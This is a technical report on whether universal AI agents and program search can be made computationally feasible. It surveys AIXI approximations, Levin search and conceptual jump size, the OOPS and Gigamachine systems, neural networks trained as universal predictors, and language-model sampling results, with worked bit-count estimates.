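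For any computable environment, the sum of AIXI's expected squared prediction errors is at most K · ln 2, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. If the environment with the light took 1,000 bits to describe, the total would be at most 693, however long the agent ran. Veness and colleagues prove a similar bound for mixtures over a restricted class. Their bound replaces K with the description length of the best model in the class and adds a term for how badly that model fits. In the example, the tree that fits takes over a million bits, so the limit is above 700,000. If no tree fits, the extra term can keep growing forever, and the theorem then puts no finite limit on the total error.

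An agent with a restricted class of models also loses AIXI's claim to be the best general agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains this claim as meaning that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Even so, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its universal prior is badly chosen. One such prior makes the agent strongly believe that any departure from a certain policy will bring zero reward forever, so it may never depart from that policy and discover that the belief is false. A universal class therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but a restricted class can fail even with a sensible prior.

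### Later agents

Veness and colleagues suggested replacing the last D bits with D yes-or-no questions about the history, which keeps the calculation efficient. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) and ran it on a 12-core desktop processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. Their main test was controlling an epidemic among 1,133 people connected by 5,451 email contacts. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and these states alone allow about 10^682 combinations. At each step the agent can vaccinate or quarantine a group of people, or do nothing.

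The researchers gave the agent 1,489 possible questions, for example about infection rates in different parts of the network. A selection procedure kept those that best predicted rewards. With a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine almost all the time. With a stronger one, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only at certain moments. In both cases it ended the epidemic early, and it did better than two older methods when they were given the same questions.

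But the agent kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the questions didn't contain enough information to reveal this, and they expect better domain knowledge to fix it. When they used a standard method to select from the same 1,489 questions, the agent didn't improve with experience, even though the learning algorithm was the same.

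More recent work tries to avoid the computation that planning requires. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions and uses these predictions to estimate how much reward each action will bring, so it doesn't need to search exhaustively through possible futures. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI, but it is still a theoretical agent because it averages over a universal class of environments.

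*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) drops the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, predicts its future reward directly. At regular intervals, it inserts into its record the total reward that followed an earlier action, once enough time has passed to calculate it. A sequence predictor then estimates this total for each action available now. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Each decision needs one estimate per available action, however far ahead the rewards lie.

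Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward in the long run. The proof requires AIQI's class of predictors to include the true one, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour. For a very general class, Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a hypothetical oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle.

Kim and Lee also built a computable version of AIQI with context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI did better in all three for the same running time. However, to keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 10,000 cycles, whereas Veness and colleagues had used five million for poker. They also allowed it only 40 sampled futures per action in the grid. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders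 of magnitude more computation. The comparison shows that skipping the planning saves time, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn anything new, since all three tasks come from the 2009 paper.

Skipping the planning can also lead AIQI to choose the wrong action. Suppose that pressing the left button ten times in a row earns a reward of 1, starting with the left button and then making a mistake earns 0, and starting with any other button earns 0.3. If AIQI learns from the record of a player who completes the sequence only 15% of the time after starting it, it estimates the value of pressing the left button at 0.15. This is less than 0.3, so AIQI starts with another button. An agent with a good model could work out that ten left presses earn 1. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way when it learns from someone else's behaviour.

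### Choosing the class

Optimists can reply that engineers could keep adding model classes beyond context trees without losing the old ones. Veness and colleagues note that two mixtures are easy to combine into one that covers both classes. If each gets half the weight, the combination needs at most one bit more to encode the data than the better of the two, and its computing time is the sum of theirs. Combining a thousand classes this way would add at most about ten bits and take about a thousand times the computation.

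That is a sensible way to build better predictors, but efficient averaging depends on structure that the models share, and richer classes may have less of it. Willems and colleagues had already described three classes much larger than the one in context tree weighting. According to Veness and colleagues, predicting with them takes time exponential in the depth D, which is infeasible at a depth of 96.

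Critics can reply that the intelligence then lies in choosing the class. In the example with the light, the one question "was the bit 20 places back a 1?" reduces a million contexts to two, and the agent learns the rule within a few rounds, but whoever wrote the question had already solved the problem. The epidemic experiment supports this objection, since its success depended on which questions the researchers supplied and how they selected among them. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) makes this dependence explicit with an agent that, while running, turns knowledge from an outside source, such as a human expert, into new candidate models.

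A computer could also search for the questions itself, but each question is a small program. The six characters of `h[-20]` are 48 bits, so a blind search would have to test about 2.8 × 10^14 strings, which would take just over three days at a billion tests per second. An 11-character question would take almost ten billion years. Yang-Zhao and colleagues needed only 1,489 candidates because they built them from a few hand-picked quantities, such as infection rates and the agent's recent actions.

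## Using past solutions to shorten the next search

A search can also build its own vocabulary by solving easier problems first and reusing the solutions. Such reuse is one of the oldest reasons given for thinking the exponent can stay small, and it works in small experiments. But each halving of the search time requires one bit of information about the next solution, and that information has to come from earlier solutions.

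### Conceptual jump size

*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) applies Solomonoff's theory of prediction to problem solving. It starts with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but a different price and chance of winning. A gambler spends the least on average before winning by placing the bets in order of probability divided by price, highest first. Suppose one bet costs $1 and wins 10% of the time, while another costs $20 and wins half the time. A gambler who stops after winning or after trying both bets spends $19 on average when starting with the $1 bet, and $20.50 when starting with the $20 bet.

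In a program search, running time takes the place of the price. The *conceptual jump size* of a solution is

t / p

where t is its running time and p its prior probability. A solution that takes 1,000 steps and has a probability of one in 1,024 has a conceptual jump size of about a million steps, and Levin search finds it within a small multiple of that. If p is simply 2^(−l), the logarithm of the jump size is l + log₂ t, the cost by which Levin search orders programs. Solomonoff chose the name "in analogy with human problem solving", according to a passage that Grace Solomonoff quotes in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*.

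The probability p can reflect everything the searcher knows about the problem, not just length. Solomonoff wrote that when p includes all of this knowledge, Levin search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method, or at most four times as long if the searcher may revise the probabilities along the way. He warned against concluding that this had solved most of AI, because someone still has to express the knowledge as probabilities. He compared that work to building an expert system, in which programmers turn a specialist's knowledge into rules.

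### Many small jumps instead of a large one

Suppose a 100-bit program consists of ten pieces of ten bits each, and a test can confirm each piece before the search moves on to the next. Each piece has 1,024 candidates, so the whole search needs at most 10,240 tests instead of up to 2^100.

In general, l bits in steps of s bits take at most (l/s) · 2^s tests. For the million-bit program of the earlier examples, this gives:

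| Bits per step | Steps | Tests at most | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^8 | 0.000027 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 5.2 × 10^10 | 0.000036 |
| 40 | 25,000 | 2.7 × 10^16 | 0.000055 |

With steps of 10 or 20 bits, the exponent is below the limit of 0.00004 from the first example. The work now doubles with each bit of the step instead of each bit of the program, so the largest step determines nearly all of the work. If one of the 100,000 steps needed 60 bits, it would take up to 10^18 tests, ten billion times as many as all the others together.

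Solomonoff (1979) had already planned a similar machine in *LevinSearch79*, a set of private notes. It would split a large body of data into smaller problems and arrange them in a *training sequence*, so that regularities found early would help later. He wanted each problem to need about ten new bits, or perhaps up to 20. He wrote that without both the splitting and the ordering, finding short codes for large bodies of data is usually "TransComputable", meaning beyond any feasible computation.

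The saving depends on the intermediate tests. Each test singles out one candidate in 1,024, which supplies ten bits of information about the program, so ten tests supply all 100. If the only test is whether the finished program works, nothing confirms the first piece, and the search must again cover up to 2^100 candidates. Some problems seem to have no intermediate tests. A good cipher, for example, gives no sign that the first ten bits of a guessed key are right. A piece can also pass its own test and still be useless for what comes next.

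Somebody also has to find the pieces and put them in order. Solomonoff listed this among the major unsolved problems in 1979, and his 1989 paper, *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability*, is about designing problem sequences. He explains in *MAIN Points of Algorithmic Probability* (1985) that conceptual jump size can be used to plan such sequences without running any programs. But a designer can calculate the size of a jump only for a solution that is already known. Solomonoff notes in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that faster computers help a little, because they allow larger jumps and so make the sequences easier to write. A computer a thousand times faster can manage jumps that are ten bits larger.

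Grace Solomonoff passes on an objection from Alex Solomonoff, who wondered how a machine taught in this way could learn anything its teacher doesn't know. It could run short searches on all the data it can find and treat each regularity as a lesson. But there are a great many ways to divide the data, and finding a good one would take more undirected search. According to the paper, this would probably be very slow. Training sequences could still work for human-level intelligence, since people already know how to do what such a program would have to do, but the objection means that writing the sequence may be most of the work.

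### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* put incremental search into practice with the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS). OOPS receives a series of problems and looks for a single program that solves every problem received so far. It stores each successful program permanently. Later programs can call a stored program, or copy it and edit the copy. They can also begin with instructions that change the probabilities of later instructions, for example by making the instructions in a certain stored program more likely.

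OOPS divides its time much as Levin search does, letting no program run for longer than its probability times the total search time (Schmidhuber, 2003, *The New AI*). If no program succeeds, OOPS doubles the limit.

OOPS spends about half its time extending the newest stored program and the other half trying programs that start from scratch. Testing an extension takes little time because OOPS has to run it only on the newest problem. The stored program already solves the earlier problems without reaching the added code.

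Schmidhuber shows that OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search with the same probabilities. A factor of two comes from dividing the time between extensions and fresh starts, another from doubling the time limit, and another from restoring the memory after each trial. This bound is useful only if the solution's probability is high enough. If it is 2^(−100), even the ideal search would take too long to be practical.

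His main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. But a short program solves the puzzle for any number of disks. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it, calling itself for the first and last steps.

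On a personal computer with a 1.5 GHz processor, OOPS failed to get beyond three disks in a week. Schmidhuber then started it on an easier task, writing n 1s followed by n 2s for any given n. Within an hour, it had clumsy code that worked for n up to 5, extended a little for each new n. After 0.3 days, it found a new five-instruction program that called itself and worked for every n. OOPS then solved the 24 remaining sizes, up to n = 30, in another 20 milliseconds.

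OOPS then found a program that solves the Hanoi puzzle at any size within two or three days (Schmidhuber gives both figures). Running it on every size up to 30 disks took about one more day. Over the whole four-day search, OOPS tested about 94 billion program prefixes.

The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of all the instructions in the stored solution to the easier task, and the other seven include three different instructions from that solution. Schmidhuber estimates that the easier task made the search roughly 1,000 times faster. At that rate, a three-day search would have taken about eight years without the easier task.

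A factor of 1,000 is about ten bits. The three opening instructions have a probability of 0.003, which takes 8.4 bits, so they must have made the remaining seven about 330,000 times more likely, a gain of about 18 bits. Using past experience takes some bits because a program has to specify which part of it to apply.

Picking out a stored program takes more bits as the number of stored programs grows. If all are equally likely, it takes about 10 bits with 1,000 programs and about 20 with a million. Schmidhuber also expects the useful parts of earlier solutions to become harder to find and edit. He thinks many later programs will therefore mainly contain knowledge about how to use the earlier ones.

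The experiment is good evidence that learning from one task can speed up the search for a solution to another, but Schmidhuber gave OOPS a lot of help. He chose the preliminary task and added instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of the pegs. He also made the relevant instructions more likely before each phase and represented each peg by a symbol, which he calls "substantial, nontrivial prior knowledge". These choices probably saved more than the ten bits OOPS learned.

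### Gigamachine

In *Gigamachine*, Özkural (2017) describes a similar system that searches for programs in Scheme, a general-purpose programming language. A grammar lists the choices available at each point in a program, and each choice has a probability. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices used to build it.

After each solution, the system adjusts the grammar. It counts how often each choice occurs in the solutions so far and sets

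new probability = 0.2 · observed frequency + 0.8 · old probability

If a choice has a probability of 0.05 and the solutions made it half the time, its probability rises to 0.14. A program that makes this choice three times then becomes about 22 times as likely, if nothing else changes. The system also adds each solution to the language as a procedure that later programs can call.

Özkural measured search time mainly by the number of programs tried. The logical function "nand", which is false only if both inputs are true, took 8,413,333 trials. The next problem, "nor", which is true only if both inputs are false, took 427,582 trials, about a twentieth as many. This reduction corresponds to 4.3 bits. Özkural doesn't report how long "nor" takes without "nand" before it, but learning probably explains most of the difference, because programs of the same length compute the two functions. The solution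 to "nand" was `(not (if y x y))`, and `(not (if y y x))` computes "nor".

Elsewhere the gain was small. The system took 25,806 trials to find a program that squares a number and 25,056 to find one for the fourth power, which reused the squaring program. The last problem was the factorial function. The system found a program that was right for the first four examples, 0 to 3, then ran for more than a day without finding one that also gave 4! = 24, and Özkural stopped it.

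He explained that adjusting probabilities can't add much information, because a grammar contains a limited number of them and each can hold only a few useful bits. He therefore proposed two further updates, which he hadn't yet built. One would learn general patterns, such as a typical way for a function to call itself, and leave the details open. The other would find pieces of code that occur in many solutions and add them to the language.

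### Libraries of reusable code

A library shortens programs by naming pieces of code they often use. Suppose a library has 1,000 entries, one of which is a 60-bit piece of code. A program can refer to that piece with about ten bits, which makes the program 50 bits shorter and about 10^15 times as likely. A program that uses the piece twice becomes 100 bits shorter. But programs that don't use the library become slightly less likely, since some of the probability now goes to its entries. Özkural observed occasional slowdowns of this kind.

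DreamCoder, a later system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, builds its library automatically. It looks for pieces that its solutions have in common and adds them to its language as new functions.

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Ray Solomonoff points out that if a system can compress its solutions to half their length, each solution's probability rises to its square root. A probability of one in a trillion becomes one in a million, and the search takes a millionth of the time. In this report's terms, the effective exponent falls from 1 to 0.5. A million-bit program would need a compression ratio of about 25,000 to bring the exponent down to 0.00004.

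### Information as speed

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) ask how much any kind of experience can shorten a search. They consider problems with a checker, a program that decides whether a proposed solution is correct. Writing code that passes a set of tests is an example. Levin search eventually solves any such problem that has a solution, so learning can only help by making the search faster.

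Their solver moves from state to state at random, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning word by word. This makes running time ambiguous. To find a secret 40-bit string, a solver can try every string in order, which takes up to 2^40 tests. Or it can guess the first ten bits at random and try only the remaining 30. A run then takes at most 2^30 tests, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds, so the total work hasn't changed. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful run by its probability. This is Solomonoff's conceptual jump size, applied to a chain of reasoning instead of a program.

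The theorem follows quickly. Let h be a run that solves the new task, T its length, p its probability before learning from some data D, and p′ its probability afterwards. The search costs T/p before and T/p′ after, and T cancels:

speed-up = (T/p) / (T/p′) = p′/p

Taking base-2 logarithms gives

log₂ speed-up = log₂(1/p) − log₂(1/p′)

The right-hand side is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. Achille and Soatto call this the algorithmic information that the solution shares with the data. If the probability rises from 2^(−40) to 2^(−15), the data have supplied 25 bits and the search is about 34 million times faster. Because 15 bits remain, the search still takes about 33,000 times as long as running the solution. Likewise, a hint of ten well-chosen bits in the instructions makes the search about 1,024 times faster.

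Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the proof is simple algebra once the measure of time is defined. The theorem doesn't provide a way to extract the information from the data, and a solver that learns the wrong patterns can make the correct solution less likely and the search slower. For the best possible speed-up, they use a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute.

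### Limits to what experience can supply

The saving also depends on where the problems come from. Suppose a process q generates the past problems and the new one, each independently of the others. The solver can then learn about q from the past problems, but they contain no other information about the new one. So however many past problems the solver studies, they can't supply more bits than the shortest description of q contains.

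If problems came from the universal prior, a universal agent would have almost nothing to learn from experience, because a few lines are enough to define that prior. Achille and Soatto show that the chance that a new solution shares more than k bits with n past solutions is at most a constant times n · 2^(−k). With a million past solutions and a constant of one, the chance of saving more than 40 bits is below one in a million. Experience therefore shortens a search only if the world has a rich and specific structure.

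Human language seems to have such a structure. Under Hilberg's law, an empirical rule, the information that a text of n words shares with the next n words grows roughly as n^β, where β is about 0.8. If solutions behave the same way, the saving has no fixed ceiling. Achille and Soatto calculate that with enough training data, the saving for a solution of T tokens (words or parts of words) approaches T^β bits. For 10,000 tokens this is about 1,600 bits, which would speed up the search far more than any hardware could.

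Even so, a large speed-up may fall far short of making the search feasible. Achille and Soatto illustrate the law with an artificial text that states facts about the world in random order. A reader can learn the facts but can't predict which one comes next, and the number of bits needed to specify the order grows in proportion to T, faster than T^0.8. If a solution of 10,000 tokens had just one such bit per token, it would contain 10,000 bits that couldn't be predicted from any amount of experience. Real solutions are surely less random than this, and many different ones may pass the check, so the actual search may be easier.

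The amount of training data needed is also uncertain. Achille and Soatto estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 tokens of training data, though they consider this far too low for a model trained from scratch. Their estimate uses an exponent of 1.25, but in their formula the required amount grows as T^(1/(1−β)), where T is the solution length in tokens. With β = 0.8, the exponent is 5 and the required amount is 10^20 tokens.

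### Solving without learning

Achille and Soatto warn that larger models with more time may become what they call savants, which solve problems by brute force without learning anything they can apply elsewhere. Suppose an untrained solver needs 2^60 steps for a task. To succeed in 2^40 steps, it must learn at least 20 bits. Ten bits are enough if it has 2^50 steps, and it needs none if it has 2^60, but its score is perfect in all three cases.

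Rising scores therefore don't show that a system has learned more, unless the computation per problem stays the same. Achille and Soatto recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation and penalizing slow solutions during training. Their warning is purely theoretical, and the curve they draw to illustrate it doesn't plot measured data. The warning is most relevant to tasks whose solutions can be checked reliably and with little computation, because brute force needs a huge number of checks.

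The trade between computation and learning also changes the condition from the first section. Let I be the number of bits that experience supplies about a program of l bits. A search that is otherwise blind is then feasible if

l − I + log₂ k ≤ log₂ B

where k is again the cost of a test and B the number of operations available. With 2^80 operations and 2^40 per test, experience has to supply all but 40 bits of the program. For a million-bit program, that means 999,960 bits. If many different programs would do, l can be replaced by the logarithm of the number of random trials needed to hit one of them. The 1,000-bit program with 950 free bits would need only ten bits of experience.

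A million bits is very little data, but the data have to contain information about this particular program in a form the search can use. A search can gather that information by solving easier problems, but a problem that takes ten new bits to solve adds only about ten bits of information. It would take about 100,000 such problems to accumulate a million bits, even if every bit proved useful later. Schmidhuber's sequence had 60 problems, most of which needed no new program, and Özkural's had nine.

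Nobody has written a training sequence of that length for general intelligence. The nearest substitute is the enormous amount of text and code in which people have recorded their solutions. Language models trained on it can assign probabilities to new programs.

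## Neural networks in place of blind enumeration

A trained neural network can replace blind enumeration of programs in two ways. It can learn to predict data directly, without running candidate programs for each new sequence, or it can write candidate programs for a separate checker to test. Both can save an enormous amount of search on problems that resemble the training data, but neither keeps enumeration's guarantee, which covers every program.

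### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach neural networks Solomonoff induction by example. They trained the networks on data generated by running random programs on a universal machine. With no limits on length or time, each sequence would appear with exactly the probability that the universal prior assigns to it.

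The network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The penalty is two bits if p is 1/4. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. If 90% of the training sequences that start with 0101 continue with 0, the best prediction after 0101 is 90% for 0, and the properly weighted average over all programs is also 90%. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, the network would predict exactly as Solomonoff induction does. Most of the computation would happen during training, and each later prediction would take only one pass through the network.

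Grau-Moya and colleagues built BrainPhoque, a universal programming language with seven instructions, for their experiments. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. The sampler drew an instruction only when the program reached it, much as the Busy Beaver search fills in its tables. The researchers tested five kinds of network, each in three sizes. These included Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it.

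To have an exact answer for comparison, they also trained networks on data from random context trees. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched context tree weighting with a maximum depth of 24 on sequences of 256 bits. Networks can therefore learn to imitate an average over a very large number of models without anyone programming an efficient way to compute it. But the Transformers failed badly on sequences four times as long. Context tree weighting works at any length, as Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of this line of work.

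Solomonoff induction is incomputable, so its exact penalty on the random programs can't be calculated. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on that penalty from the programs that had produced the test sequences, after removing useless instructions. All the networks did better than this limit, although they never saw the programs. The researchers call the limit loose, so beating it doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal. The networks' errors also grew with the length of the program that produced the sequence.

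The amount of training data suggests why. Training took 500,000 steps with 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences. If all seven instructions are equally likely, a particular run of ten opening instructions appears in one program out of 7^10, or about 280 million, so training would usually miss it. The networks can therefore be right about longer programs only through features that those programs' outputs share with the outputs of others. Many outputs look alike, since only about one program in 5,000 printed anything other than a regular pattern.

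Choosing each instruction with probabilities that depended on the previous two raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137, equivalent to about seven bits. The researchers proved that such a change preserves universality under mild conditions, chiefly that every program keeps some chance of appearing. In effect, the change replaces one universal machine with another on which the interesting programs are shorter.

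Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks they hadn't been trained on, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks learned generally useful patterns, but say they can't guarantee that the networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff induction.

### What a small average error can hide

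How much of the original guarantee survives if the imitation is slightly imperfect? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked this out. Let η be the network's average extra penalty, in bits per sequence, compared with the ideal predictor. For an environment with Kolmogorov complexity K, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most proportional to K. For the network, the limit is proportional to

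K + η · 2^K

For infinitely many environments, some predictor with an average extra penalty of only η does as badly as the exponential term implies, so the term is not just an artefact of the proof.

For example, suppose a sequence starts with an opening that has a probability of 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. Suppose also that a network predicts perfectly well everywhere else, but after this opening it gives 50% to each possible bit for the next billion bits. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the penalty, and the opening is so rare that the average penalty rises by less than 0.001 bits, which nobody would notice during training. On that one sequence, however, the network's total squared error is about 500 million, while Solomonoff induction's stays below 28 if a 40-bit program generates the sequence.

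For the network's error on such sequences to stay proportional to K, η would have to shrink to about K · 2^(−K), so each extra bit of program length would require almost twice the accuracy. With training, the time per prediction no longer grows exponentially with program length, but the accuracy needed for a guarantee does.

The extra error is much smaller on average. Li and Teng prove that it is only proportional to η if environments turn up as often as they did in training. For cases in between, where no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, they prove that the extra error is at most proportional to log₂ C + C · η. With C = 1,000 and η = 0.001, this sum is about 11. The result supports adding training data for tasks that are rare but important.

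Human-level intelligence doesn't require good predictions in every computable environment, so average error matters more here than worst-case error. But people also deal with situations that hardly anyone has met before, and a small average error gives little assurance of good predictions in those situations.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal way to learn the right universal prior, which is to maintain a prior over the possible priors. The paper says that this ideal is as incomputable as the original Solomonoff induction and that its advice may be just as impractical.

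### From random programs to human data

Random programs rarely output anything that people care about. Genewein and colleagues argue that text, code and mathematics collected from people can serve as a heavily biased but approximately universal substitute for that output. Their evidence includes compression, since a good predictor can also compress data. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on text, compressed images to 48% of their original size and audio to 21%, compared with 62% for PNG, a specialized image format, and 30% for FLAC, a specialized audio format.

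These figures exclude the model's size. Counting its parameters raises each figure above 14,000%, because the model is about 140 times as large as the gigabyte of data it compresses. This matters for the comparison with Solomonoff induction, which gives long programs very little weight. Smaller networks avoid the problem but seem to lose the generality. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, found that small networks can compress several kinds of data well after training on them, but generally transfer poorly to other kinds.

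Chess provides a more direct example of a network learning the results of a search. According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce the position values that a strong chess engine had calculated for 10 million games. Without looking ahead through possible moves, the network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the engine at 50 milliseconds per move. In tournament play, the network's rating was 412 points lower than the engine's, which means it would score about 9% of the points against the engine.

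So the network could play without searching, but only after the engine had searched the 530 million training positions. At 50 milliseconds each, labelling them would take one processor about ten months. This is worthwhile if the network then plays many games, but it requires a search that already works. For human-level intelligence, recorded human behaviour might take the place of the engine.

An agent that learns from such records can also suffer from what Genewein and colleagues call causal delusion. Suppose the records show experts who know where the gold is and always open the right door. A network that imitates them may open a door at random and then predict gold behind it, because the doors the experts opened always had gold behind them. It treats its own action as evidence of where the gold is. AIXI avoids this mistake because it distinguishes its actions from its observations. A network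 needs to act and see what happens to learn this distinction, which it can't do with a fixed collection of text.

### Programs from a network, tested by a checker

When a network proposes programs and a checker tests them, the number of attempts directly measures the search effort. If one proposal in 1,000 works, that effort is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the program is. Blind enumeration would have to search over every bit of the program. In Achille and Soatto's terms, training has reduced the number of bits needed to describe the solution.

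*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how many problems language models solve at least once in up to 10,000 attempts. The tasks included competition mathematics (MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite).

| Model and task | Attempts | Attempts in bits | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 1 | 0 | 15.9% |
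| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 250 | 8.0 | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 100 | 6.6 | 82.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 10,000 | 13.3 | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 1 | 0 | 0.02% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 10,000 | 13.3 | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 1 | 0 | 0.27% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 10,000 | 13.3 | 57% |
| Pythia, all eight sizes, programming contests | 10,000 | 13.3 | 0% |

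These models are old, but the table shows how large the saving can be. A ten-line correction with 40 characters per line is 3,200 bits long. If a model finds it once in 250 attempts, the effective exponent is 8/3,200, or 0.0025, which is lower than in any of the exhaustive searches but still about 60 times the limit of 0.00004 for a million-bit program.

The mathematics results are weaker evidence because the researchers compared only final answers. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a program that prints random numbers in that range will probably hit it within 10,000 attempts, so some of the small Pythia model's successes may be luck. Lucky guesses are much less likely on the contest programming problems, where programs have to pass tests, and the Pythia models solved none of those. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little code in training. Such a model's chance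 of writing a correct program on each attempt may be 2^-20 or 2^-2000, and we can't tell which from 10,000 failures.

The success rate rises slowly with more attempts because problems differ in difficulty. If every problem had a one-in-1,000 chance of being solved on each attempt, only about 0.005% would remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. In real collections, many problems have a far smaller chance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses the resulting pattern, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. If that power were one half, four times as many attempts (two more bits) would raise success from 25% to 50%, and another factor of four would raise it to 71%.

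More attempts help only if something can pick out the correct ones. When the researchers selected among Llama-3-8B's answers to math problems by majority vote or another model's ratings, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts improved accuracy at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among the attempts, but these methods often failed to select it. This limitation is serious because no quick and reliable test is known for a program meant to be generally intelligent.

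Each proposal also takes much more computation than writing down a random string. Brown and colleagues estimate roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with eight billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10^13 operations, or 2^44, to write 1,000 tokens. With the budget of 2^80 operations from the first section, it could make about 2^36 proposals, not counting the computation used for training. A blind search that spends 2^20 operations on each candidate could test 2^60 candidates. The network therefore beats blind search only if it makes the solution more than 2^24 times as likely per proposal, which is equivalent to saving 24 bits. At about four characters per token, the program has 32,000 bits, so saving 24 is easy for any model that has learned the programming language.

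### Improving programs step by step

A network can also start from a program that already works a little. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, evolves programs this way. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, an automatic test scores the changed versions, and the best ones become the starting points for the next round. *From AGI to ASI* lists faster methods of matrix multiplication and improvements to chip circuits among AlphaEvolve's results.

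As in any search that confirms one piece at a time, the attempts needed for each improvement add up instead of multiplying. But each improvement has to raise the score by itself, or the search will discard it.

More recent examples in *From AGI to ASI* also depend on checkers. They include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Another example is the translation of Bun, a software project with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At 30 characters per line, the code has about 120 million bits, far more than the million in the earlier example. The translation is impressive engineering, but nearly all the information about what the new program should do was already in the old one. It is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to find a program of that length without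 an existing one to copy.

The same list includes candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. If one of them is correct, a faster method exists for that problem, but program search wouldn't automatically become fast. Expressing "some program prints this output" as an instance of that problem requires variables for the steps of the computation, so the instance grows with the program's running time as well as its length.

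### Why gradient descent is not enumeration

Neural networks owe their success mostly to *gradient descent*, a training method that repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Suppose a model has one parameter with the value 1, the best value is 3, and the error is the squared distance between them. A blind search would learn only that 1 is wrong. The slope of the error at 1 is −4, so increasing the parameter would reduce the error. For a network with billions of parameters, one calculation gives the slope for every parameter and takes only a few times as long as running the network.

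This greatly reduces the computation needed. Eight billion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 128 billion bits. If training takes 2^80 operations, the effective exponent is at most 80 divided by 128 billion, or about 6 × 10^(−10). This figure overstates the method's advantage, because a huge number of parameter settings work about equally well and most of the bits are unconstrained, but nobody would expect to find a good language model by testing random settings.

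Gradient descent needs an error that falls gradually, and some simple rules don't provide one. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, gives parity as the standard example. Some of 100 input bits are secretly selected, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. A guess about which bits were selected that is wrong about only one of them still matches the correct output only half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about almost all of them. Training therefore has no slope to follow and has to search blindly.

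The rule is short, and a program could work out the selection from a little over 100 examples by solving a system of equations, so Solomonoff induction would learn the rule quickly. Dmitry notes that a network could still solve the problem indirectly, for example if it had already learned enough language and logic to set up the equations. But this depends on the rest of its training and is not guaranteed to work in general.

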